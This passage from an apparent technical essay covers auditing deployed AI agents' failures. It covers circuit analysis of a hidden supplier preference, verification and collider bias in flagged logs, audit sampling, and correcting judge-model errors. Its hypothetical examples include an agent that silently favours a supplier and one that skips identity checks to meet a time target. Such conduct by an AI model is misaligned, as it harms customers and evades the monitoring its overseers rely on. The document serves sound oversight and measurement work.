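Suppose randomized trials have confirmed that the agent favors supplier A, and researchers then analyze the circuits behind 20 calls in which it chose A. An indifferent agent would have made about 50 of every 53 such choices too. The preference would therefore have changed the outcome of only about one of the 20 calls, and researchers couldn't tell from the log which one it was.

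The first step is to find out how the preference is distributed across calls. An agent that picks A 53% of the time overall might pick it with a probability of 0.53 in every call. Or it might pick A half the time in 94% of calls and always in the other 6%, perhaps those that mention a particular product. Swapping the names in a few hundred calls and resampling each version many times would distinguish the two cases. In the second case, those 6% of calls are good candidates for ordinary circuit analysis.

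If the bias is spread over all the calls, the investigator has to compare groups of calls. The investigator prepares two versions of each task, one with A's name on the first offer and one with it on the second, and records the model's activations just before it starts its answer. Averaging the difference between the two versions over all the tasks cancels most of what is specific to any one task.

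Group size matters here as it did for the choices. Suppose A's name shifts some activation by a tenth of its usual spread. With ten separate calls in each group, the difference between the averages has a standard error of 0.45 times the spread, which is too large to detect the shift. With 1,100 in each group, the standard error is about 0.04 times the spread, and using the same tasks in both groups reduces it further. A model has thousands of activations at every layer, so the investigator should again look for differences in one half of the tasks and test them on the other half.

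A difference found this way may still be harmless. The activations have to differ somewhere, because the model must represent which offer belongs to A. Repeating the comparison with two suppliers, neither of which the agent favors, would show what differences this produces without a preference.

To test whether the remaining difference causes the tilt, the investigator removes it while the model runs and counts the choices again. If it is the cause, A's share should fall from 53% towards 50%. Removing a random direction of the same strength should leave the share at 53%. Detecting the fall by counting choices takes about 4,400 calls with the intervention and as many without it. If the agent answers without reasoning first, the investigator can instead read the probability the model assigns to choosing each supplier, which takes far fewer calls. The agent should still choose the better offer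 when the offers differ, because an intervention that made it choose at random would also bring A's share to 50%.

Gong and colleagues followed much the same steps in their work on tool calls, but they selected pairs of prompts in which changing one verb reversed the decision, so the effect was far stronger than a shift of three percentage points.

Activations can also help find dispositions that nobody suspected. In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied how a model's behavior changed as it trained on Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate and sometimes betray each other. They used a sparse autoencoder to list the features active in the text of 900 games from 25 stages of one training run. They then looked for features that became more or less common during training, and had a language model group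 related ones.

To test the results, the researchers gave judge models two short passages and asked which came from later in training, with and without a description of the suspected change. The description significantly improved the answers for 26 of 29 groups of features (90%), nine of 20 single features (45%) and three of 14 changes that a language model had proposed from summaries of the games (21%). One group tracked a change in how often the model corrected itself in mid-thought, and another tracked its use of a Napoleonic persona. A single feature was often too narrow to mean much, so here too the pattern appeared only when features were grouped.

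The researchers also tested the descriptions on people and found that even features that seemed interesting and helpful could hinder people in practice. In one version of the automated test, one of the two passages came from examples in which the feature was active, which made the description easier to apply than it would be to a passage drawn at random.

The player was a version of Qwen3, but these features came from Gemma, a separate model that read the games afterwards. They describe what Qwen3 wrote, not how it decided what to write. When Yan and colleagues added what they had learned to an untrained player's instructions, its score improved by 14.2%. To find what causes one of these habits in Qwen3, they would have to record Qwen3's own activations over many games, change them, and count how often the habit still appears.

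## Estimating what the flags missed

Counting only flagged episodes gives the wrong estimate of how often something happens. In the running example, the conspicuous cause accounts for 270 of the 340 flagged failures (79%) but only 30% of all failures.

The error comes from the difference in recall between the two kinds of failure:

$$\frac{0.9 \times 300}{0.9 \times 300 + 0.1 \times 700} \approx 0.79$$

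If the flags caught half of each kind of failure, they would miss more of the conspicuous ones, but each kind's share of the flagged failures would match its share of all failures. Reading the flagged episodes more carefully doesn't correct the shares, because the investigators have already classified each of those episodes correctly.

### Why recall requires unflagged episodes

Dividing each count by its recall would correct the distortion (270 / 0.9 = 300 and 70 / 0.1 = 700), but investigators don't know the recall for real failures. They can estimate it by planting failures, but only for the kinds they think to plant, so they also have to examine unflagged episodes.

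Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. Doctors usually do a biopsy only when a screening result is abnormal, so they learn little about the cases that the screening missed. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an invented example with 500 patients. Of the 100 with an abnormal scan, 75 have a biopsy, which finds disease in 50. Of the 400 with a normal scan, 40 have a biopsy, which finds disease in five. Among patients who had a biopsy, the scan detected 50 of 55 cases, or 91%.

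A correction by Begg and Greenes applies the rates found by biopsy to everyone with the same scan result:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{100 \times \frac{50}{75}}{100 \times \frac{50}{75} + 400 \times \frac{5}{40}} = \frac{66.7}{66.7 + 50} \approx 57\%$$

The correction assumes that patients who had a biopsy resemble patients with the same scan result who did not. For agent logs, this means the estimate can't rely on unflagged episodes that someone read because a customer complained.

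Researchers often overlook verification bias. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980, 26% of which had the bias without their authors recognizing it.

The corrected figure can also be very imprecise. In the scan example, finding one diseased patient instead of two among the 40 would raise the corrected recall from 77% to 87%. Cronin and Vickers also discuss a published study that reported a corrected recall of 100% for a test that detects HPV, the virus that causes most cervical cancer. The study had found no missed cases, and a single one would have lowered the figure to 70%.

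The same thing happens if the company reads all 430 flagged episodes but only 50 random unflagged ones, among which it would find about three failures. Recall would appear to be 340 out of 343, or 99%, if the company didn't correct for the sampling. Those three failures represent about 574 among all the unflagged episodes, which lowers recall to 37%. The corrected estimate would be 47% if the sample contained two failures and 31% if it contained four.

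### Associations that the flags create

Selection can also make two unrelated things look connected. Weiskopf, Dorr and colleagues (2023), in *Healthcare utilization is a collider*, show this with an invented set of 10,000 medical charts in which people with gout have rheumatoid arthritis exactly as often as people without gout. But both conditions send patients to the rheumatology clinic, and among the 1,427 clinic patients, those with gout have rheumatoid arthritis only 0.11 times as often as those without. Someone who looked only at the clinic's charts might conclude that gout protects against rheumatoid arthritis. Epidemiologists call this Berkson's bias, after the statistician who described it in hospital data in 1946.

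Flags can have the same effect. In a hypothetical log of 10,000 episodes, 10% are unusually long, 10% contain a tool error, and the two are independent. A rule flags every episode that has either.

| | Tool error | No tool error |
|---|---|---|
| Long | 100 | 900 |
| Not long | 900 | 8,100 (not flagged) |

In the whole log, 10% of long episodes and 10% of short ones contain a tool error. Among the 1,900 flagged episodes, the share is still 10% for long episodes but 100% for short ones, because short episodes are flagged only if they contain a tool error. Investigators might infer that the company has two opposed kinds of failure. If they then looked inside the model, features that respond to a long history would appear to suppress tool errors.

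Selection can also be implicit. Weiskopf and colleagues warn that including only patients who have had something that mostly happens at the clinic, such as a joint aspiration, distorts the sample in the same way. An investigator who uses only episodes with a staff comment has the same problem if staff mostly comment on flagged episodes. *Collider bias undermines our understanding of COVID-19 disease risk and severity* adds that such selection can inflate, weaken or reverse real associations as well as create false ones.

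According to Weiskopf and colleagues, no later adjustment can repair this bias if it comes from how the study selected its subjects. A company can still sample the unflagged episodes later, but only if it kept their logs. Saving full logs only for flagged episodes is a tempting way to reduce storage, but it makes the bias permanent.

Failing to compare flagged calls with unflagged ones can mislead even without such a selection effect. Suppose a feature is active in 16 of 20 flagged calls (80%) and in 78% of all other calls. It would look like part of the explanation if only the flagged calls were examined, but a feature unrelated to the failure would be active about as often. Detecting a real difference between 80% and 78% would take about 6,500 calls in each group, and the difference would explain almost nothing.

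### Drawing and reading an audit sample

Investigators can correct all these errors with an audit sample, a random draw of unflagged episodes that they examine as closely as the flagged ones. In the running example, the company could draw 500 of its 9,570 unflagged episodes.

Every unflagged episode needs a known chance of selection, so the company must keep the random draws separate from episodes that staff chose for other reasons. *Transect (2026)*, a software package for evaluating long agent runs, calculates its spot-check rate only from reviews that a random draw triggered.

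The readers should not know which episodes were flagged, because they may read an episode less carefully if they know a judge model has cleared it. Chen, Hafeez and Paracha (2026), in *Signals*, ran a blinded comparison of three ways of choosing episodes from the customer-service benchmark τ-bench. They drew 100 episodes at random, 100 with at least ten user messages, and 100 with signs of trouble or success that a program could detect without a language model, such as repeated tool calls or a customer's thanks. They shuffled all 300 into one queue for three expert annotators. An episode counted as informative if at least two annotators thought it gave a developer enough evidence for an idea about how to improve the agent.

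| How the episodes were chosen | Informative | Informative among successful episodes |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 54% | 41% |
| At least ten user messages | 74% | 50% |
| Detected signs | 82% | 67% |

Using the detected signs to choose episodes saved reading time. But a developer who read only the selected episodes would have missed a lot, since 41% of the randomly drawn successes were informative. Some of these were examples of good work rather than hidden faults. The annotators agreed only moderately on what counted as informative, so the percentages depend on how strictly they judged it.

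### From 500 episodes to the whole log

After the reading, the investigators give each episode a weight of one divided by its probability of selection. This is the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. If $\pi_i$ is the probability that episode $i$ enters the sample, and $y_i$ is 1 if it failed from a given cause and 0 if it did not, the estimated number of failures from that cause is

$$\hat N = \sum_{i \in \text{sample}} \frac{y_i}{\pi_i}$$

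The company reads every flagged episode, so each of those has a probability of 1 and counts once. Each unflagged episode has a probability of 500 / 9,570, or about 0.052, so it stands for 19.14 episodes. The 500 would contain about 33 failures with an inconspicuous cause. Together with the 70 flagged ones, they give an estimate of

$$70 + 33 \times 19.14 \approx 702$$

The sample found these failures in 6.6% of unflagged episodes, which gives a 95% confidence interval of

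$$702 \pm 1.96 \times 9{,}570 \sqrt{\frac{0.066 \times 0.934}{500}} \approx 702 \pm 208$$

or roughly 490 to 910. The sample would also contain one or two failures with a conspicuous cause. The table assumes two and uses an exact binomial interval for them, because the formula above is unreliable for such small counts.

| Cause | Flagged failures | Found in the audit | Estimated total | Estimated recall |
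|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous | 270 | 2 | 308 (275–408) | 88% (66–98%) |
| Inconspicuous | 70 | 33 | 702 (494–910) | 10% (8–14%) |

The estimated share of the conspicuous cause is now 308 out of 1,010, or 30%, instead of 79%. The lowest plausible total for the inconspicuous cause is higher than the highest for the conspicuous one, so the company can be fairly sure that the inconspicuous cause is the larger problem. It can be much less sure of the recall for conspicuous failures, because that estimate depends on two episodes.

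The experts who labeled the Who&When benchmark needed about 27 minutes per failure. At that rate, auditing 500 episodes would take about 225 hours, though episodes without a failure may take less time. Halving the width of the interval would require about four times as many episodes.

### What it means to find nothing

If none of the 500 episodes contains a certain kind of failure, the company still can't conclude that it never happens. The highest rate that is reasonably compatible with finding none is the rate $p$ at which an empty sample would have a 5% chance:

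$$(1-p)^{500} = 0.05 \quad \Rightarrow \quad p \approx \frac{3}{500} = 0.6\%$$

Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three. Here it allows for up to 57 such failures among the 9,570 unflagged episodes.

The denominator has to be the number of separate cases. *MEMOIR (2026)*, a paper on a memory system for agents, reports an audit of 100 merges of stored memories that found no losses. An exact calculation puts the upper bound on the loss rate at 2.95%. Several models voted on the merges, but the calculation correctly uses the 100 merges rather than the larger number of votes.

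The rule also assumes that the examiner would recognize a failure. If a judge model finds no failures in 100 episodes, the result puts an upper limit on the rate at which that judge reports failures, which may be very different from the rate at which failures occur.

### How Pinterest audits its content every day

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar method that Pinterest uses daily to estimate the share of views that go to content violating a given policy. User reports would be a poor substitute because people don't report everything. The measured share correlated only weakly with confirmed reports.

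Violations are rare, so a plain random sample would contain few of them. Pinterest makes items with many views or a high risk score more likely to enter the sample. The sampling weight of item $j$ is

$$w_j = C_j^{\nu}(s_j^{\gamma} + \epsilon)$$

where $C_j$ is its number of views and $s_j$ is a risk score from existing safety models. Pinterest sets both exponents, $\nu$ and $\gamma$, to 1. The small constant $\epsilon$ gives every item some chance of selection, however safe it looks. Dividing $w_j$ by the sum of all weights gives the probability $p_j$ of picking the item in one draw.

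A language model then labels each sampled item, and the estimate undoes the unequal selection. With $Y_i = 1$ for a violation and 0 otherwise, it is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\sum_i C_i Y_i / p_i}{\sum_i C_i / p_i}$$

If two items have the same number of views but one has ten times the risk score, that item is about ten times as likely to be sampled and gets about a tenth of the weight. The risk score therefore affects which items the model examines but not whether they count as violations.

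Pinterest's system has run for more than a year and labels 10,000, 50,000 and 100,000 items a day in three policy areas. Samples drawn using the risk score contained 6.0 to 11.4 times as many violations as samples weighted by views alone. Pinterest can typically detect a relative change of 5.0% to 6.5% between one week and another. The company keeps the actual rates confidential, so outsiders can't check them against another measurement.

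Dobi and colleagues also simulated 300,000 items, 0.5% of which were violations. In samples of 10,000, using the risk score raised the share of violations from 0.5% to 1.9% and narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%. Raising $\gamma$ to 4 increased the share to 20%, but the interval became 2.9 times as wide as with $\gamma = 1$ because a few items with very large weights dominated the estimate. Making the risk score less accurate widened the interval by up to 63%, but the estimate stayed within 0.3% of the true rate. So even a poor score gives an unbiased estimate if the selection probabilities are known.

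A company with agent logs could use a judge model's suspicion score in the same way. Suppose the 1,000 unflagged episodes with the highest scores contain 250 of the 630 missed failures with an inconspicuous cause. If the company read 200 of those 1,000 episodes and 300 of the other 8,570, it would find about 63 such failures instead of 33. The estimated total would be about as precise as before, so the main benefit here would be more failures to study.

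### When the examiner makes mistakes

The judge that set the flags can't audit the unflagged episodes, because it has already cleared them. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes an agent that takes food and drink orders. Its automatic quality gate passed all 100 test conversations in one batch, but human review confirmed 23 distinct defects in them.

The gate missed them largely because the company had set it to fail a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no reply or broke a fixed rule. It ignored the judge model's quality scores. In 125 of 220 conversations, the judge noted a suspected bug, but none of these notes made the gate fail a conversation. A company should therefore check whether its judge's notes ever become flags before spending weeks on an audit.

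A different judge may be able to help with the audit, but its mistakes will affect the estimate. If researchers know the judge's recall and its false alarm rate $f$, they can correct the share $p_{\text{app}}$ of episodes that it marks as failing with the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{p_{\text{app}} - f}{\text{recall} - f}$$

In *Calibrating LLM-Based Population Estimates with Human Validation*, the job site Indeed used this correction to estimate what share of poor job recommendations it could fix with information it already had. A language model classified about 4,000 records, and people checked about 100. The model's recall was 73.5% and its false alarm rate was 22.2%. The correction raised the estimate from 56.4% to 66.6%, with a 95% confidence interval of 47.9% to 85.3%. The interval is wide mostly because people checked so few records. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge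 Evaluations (2025)* also constructs intervals that include the uncertainty in the judge's measured error rates.

For rare failures, false alarms matter more than misses. Dobi and colleagues point out that if 0.1% of items are violations and the judge wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of its detections are false. If the gate never flags a failure, $p_{\text{app}} = 0$ and the corrected estimate is zero or negative, however many failures there are.

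Human readings can also be combined with a judge's verdicts more efficiently. Suppose a second judge reads all 9,570 unflagged episodes, catches 70% of the 660 failures among them and wrongly marks 5% of the sound episodes as failures. People then read a random 500 of the same episodes. The table shows how precisely three methods would estimate the number of missed failures.

| Method | 95% margin of error |
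|---|---|
| Use only the 500 human readings | ±210 |
| Use the 500 readings to measure the judge's error rates, then apply Rogan–Gladen | ±320 |
| Use the 500 readings to find the failure rate among episodes the judge marked and among those it cleared, then apply each rate to the rest of that group | ±180 |

The second method is worse than using no judge, because it uses the human readings only to measure the judge's errors. The third is the Begg and Greenes correction with the judge's verdict in place of the scan result. Rogan–Gladen is still useful if the human checks come from a different set of episodes with a different failure rate, but it requires the judge's error rates to be the same in both sets.

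Those error rates can change considerably. In *Measurement Boundaries in LLM Financial Agent Evaluation (2026)*, researchers put known rule violations into valid agent runs and asked language models to find them. On trading tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's recall for the original violation fell from 93% to 30% when the run contained a second defect. Recall measured on episodes with one planted failure may therefore greatly overstate a judge's recall on episodes with several failures. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation (2026)* also warns, in its checklist, against using one set of error rates for several models without justification. If the company changes the model behind its agent, it should measure the judge's errors again.

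People miss failures too. Zhang and colleagues had two annotators independently read 80 conversations without seeing the automatic verdicts. One found defects in 15 and the other in nine, with eight in common. In seven of the eight conversations where they disagreed, one annotator had missed a genuine defect. If the annotators missed defects independently of each other, the estimated total is $15 \times 9 / 8 \approx 17$ conversations with defects. The true number is probably higher, because both readers are likely to miss a subtle defect. The company could estimate what its own readers miss in a similar way, by having two people read part of the audit sample.

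### Dividing a small budget for circuit analysis

The audit also gives the investigators better candidates for the 20 circuit analyses. Twenty calls from random flagged episodes would mostly involve the conspicuous cause. Drawing 20 random calls from the whole log would remove that imbalance, but only about two of them would come from failing episodes. Even if every failing episode had one decisive call, the sample would have only about a 5% chance of including a decisive call.

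A more useful division might be 12 calls from failures, six matched calls from sound unflagged episodes, and two random calls. Four of the 12 would involve the conspicuous cause and eight the inconspicuous one, to reflect the estimated shares.

Finding those eight would be difficult. The company knows of 103 failures with an inconspicuous cause, 70 from the flags and 33 from the audit. If a judge identifies the right call in 15% of them, as assumed earlier for flagged episodes, that gives about 15 usable calls, only five of them from the audit. The investigators could confirm each candidate by correcting the call and rerunning the episode, then use the five from the audit and three from flagged episodes. They should also report how many failures had no confirmed call, because the failures with one may differ from the rest.

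Eight calls are enough to detect a dominant mechanism but could easily miss a rare one. If they were a random sample of all such failures and all eight showed the same mechanism, the investigators could be 95% confident that it occurred in at least 69% of those failures. But a mechanism behind 10% of the failures would have a 43% chance of not appearing in the sample.

The matched calls show whether the proposed mechanism is also active when nothing goes wrong. They should have the same type of task as the failing calls, a similar position in the episode and a history of similar length. The 90 flagged episodes that turned out to be sound may be a poor source of matched calls, even though someone has already read them. Something such as a tool error triggered their flags, and they may resemble the failures in that respect. *A critical appraisal of epidemiological studies comes from basic knowledge*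 describes the same mistake in medicine, where researchers choose their comparison group from hospital patients instead of the population that the cases came from.

Matching on too much can hide the cause. In the refund case, comparing refund calls only with other calls that retrieved a memory of a highly rated refund would hide the memory's effect. That comparison would instead be useful for studying why the same memory only sometimes leads to a refund.

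The two random calls test the method of analysis. If an investigator who doesn't know which calls failed finds an equally convincing "failure mechanism" in a harmless call, the explanations of the real failures deserve less trust. The investigators can use several hundred random calls to measure how often a feature is active in ordinary calls, because this takes only one pass through the model per call and no circuit analysis.

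Choosing failures more often than their share of the log doesn't spoil such comparisons. Weiskopf and colleagues explain that selecting cases by outcome alone distorts absolute risks but preserves the relative ones, which is why medical researchers can deliberately oversample sick people. Suppose a feature is active in 40% of the relevant calls in failing episodes and 10% of comparable calls in sound ones. The odds of finding it active are six times as high in failures, however many of each the investigators chose. To calculate how often an episode with the active feature fails, they also need the overall failure rate. With the 10% that the audit suggests, the result is

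$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.40}{0.10 \times 0.40 + 0.90 \times 0.10} \approx 31\%$$

If the same calculation used the 79% failure rate among flagged episodes, it would give 94%, and the company might start blocking every call where the feature is active.

The comparison is fair only if the feature didn't affect which failures the investigators selected. They can test this by measuring the feature in flagged failures and in failures from the audit. If it is active in 40% of the flagged failures but only 12% of the audit failures, it probably has more to do with why those episodes were flagged than with why they failed.

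### Causes that an audit cannot count

An audit counts only the problems an examiner can recognize in a single episode. An examiner could read 500 of the purchasing agent's orders and find nothing wrong, even though the agent slightly prefers supplier A. The rule of three would then give an upper bound of 0.6% on the rate of bad orders, although the preference decided about 3% of the choices.

An examiner can correctly count a failure caused by a silent decision but record the wrong cause. In the identity-check example, an examiner would count the skipped check as a failure but probably record the agent's stated reason as the cause instead of the time target. If a silent decision leads to a result that looks acceptable, the examiner won't count it at all.

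A random sample can still help once someone suspects a particular cause. The company could draw 100 random calls in which the agent had to decide whether to check a customer's identity. It would run each call 20 times with the time target and 20 times without it, or 4,000 model calls in total. The average difference would show how much the target changes the agent's behavior across all such calls, including those in episodes that no flag or reader had marked as failing.
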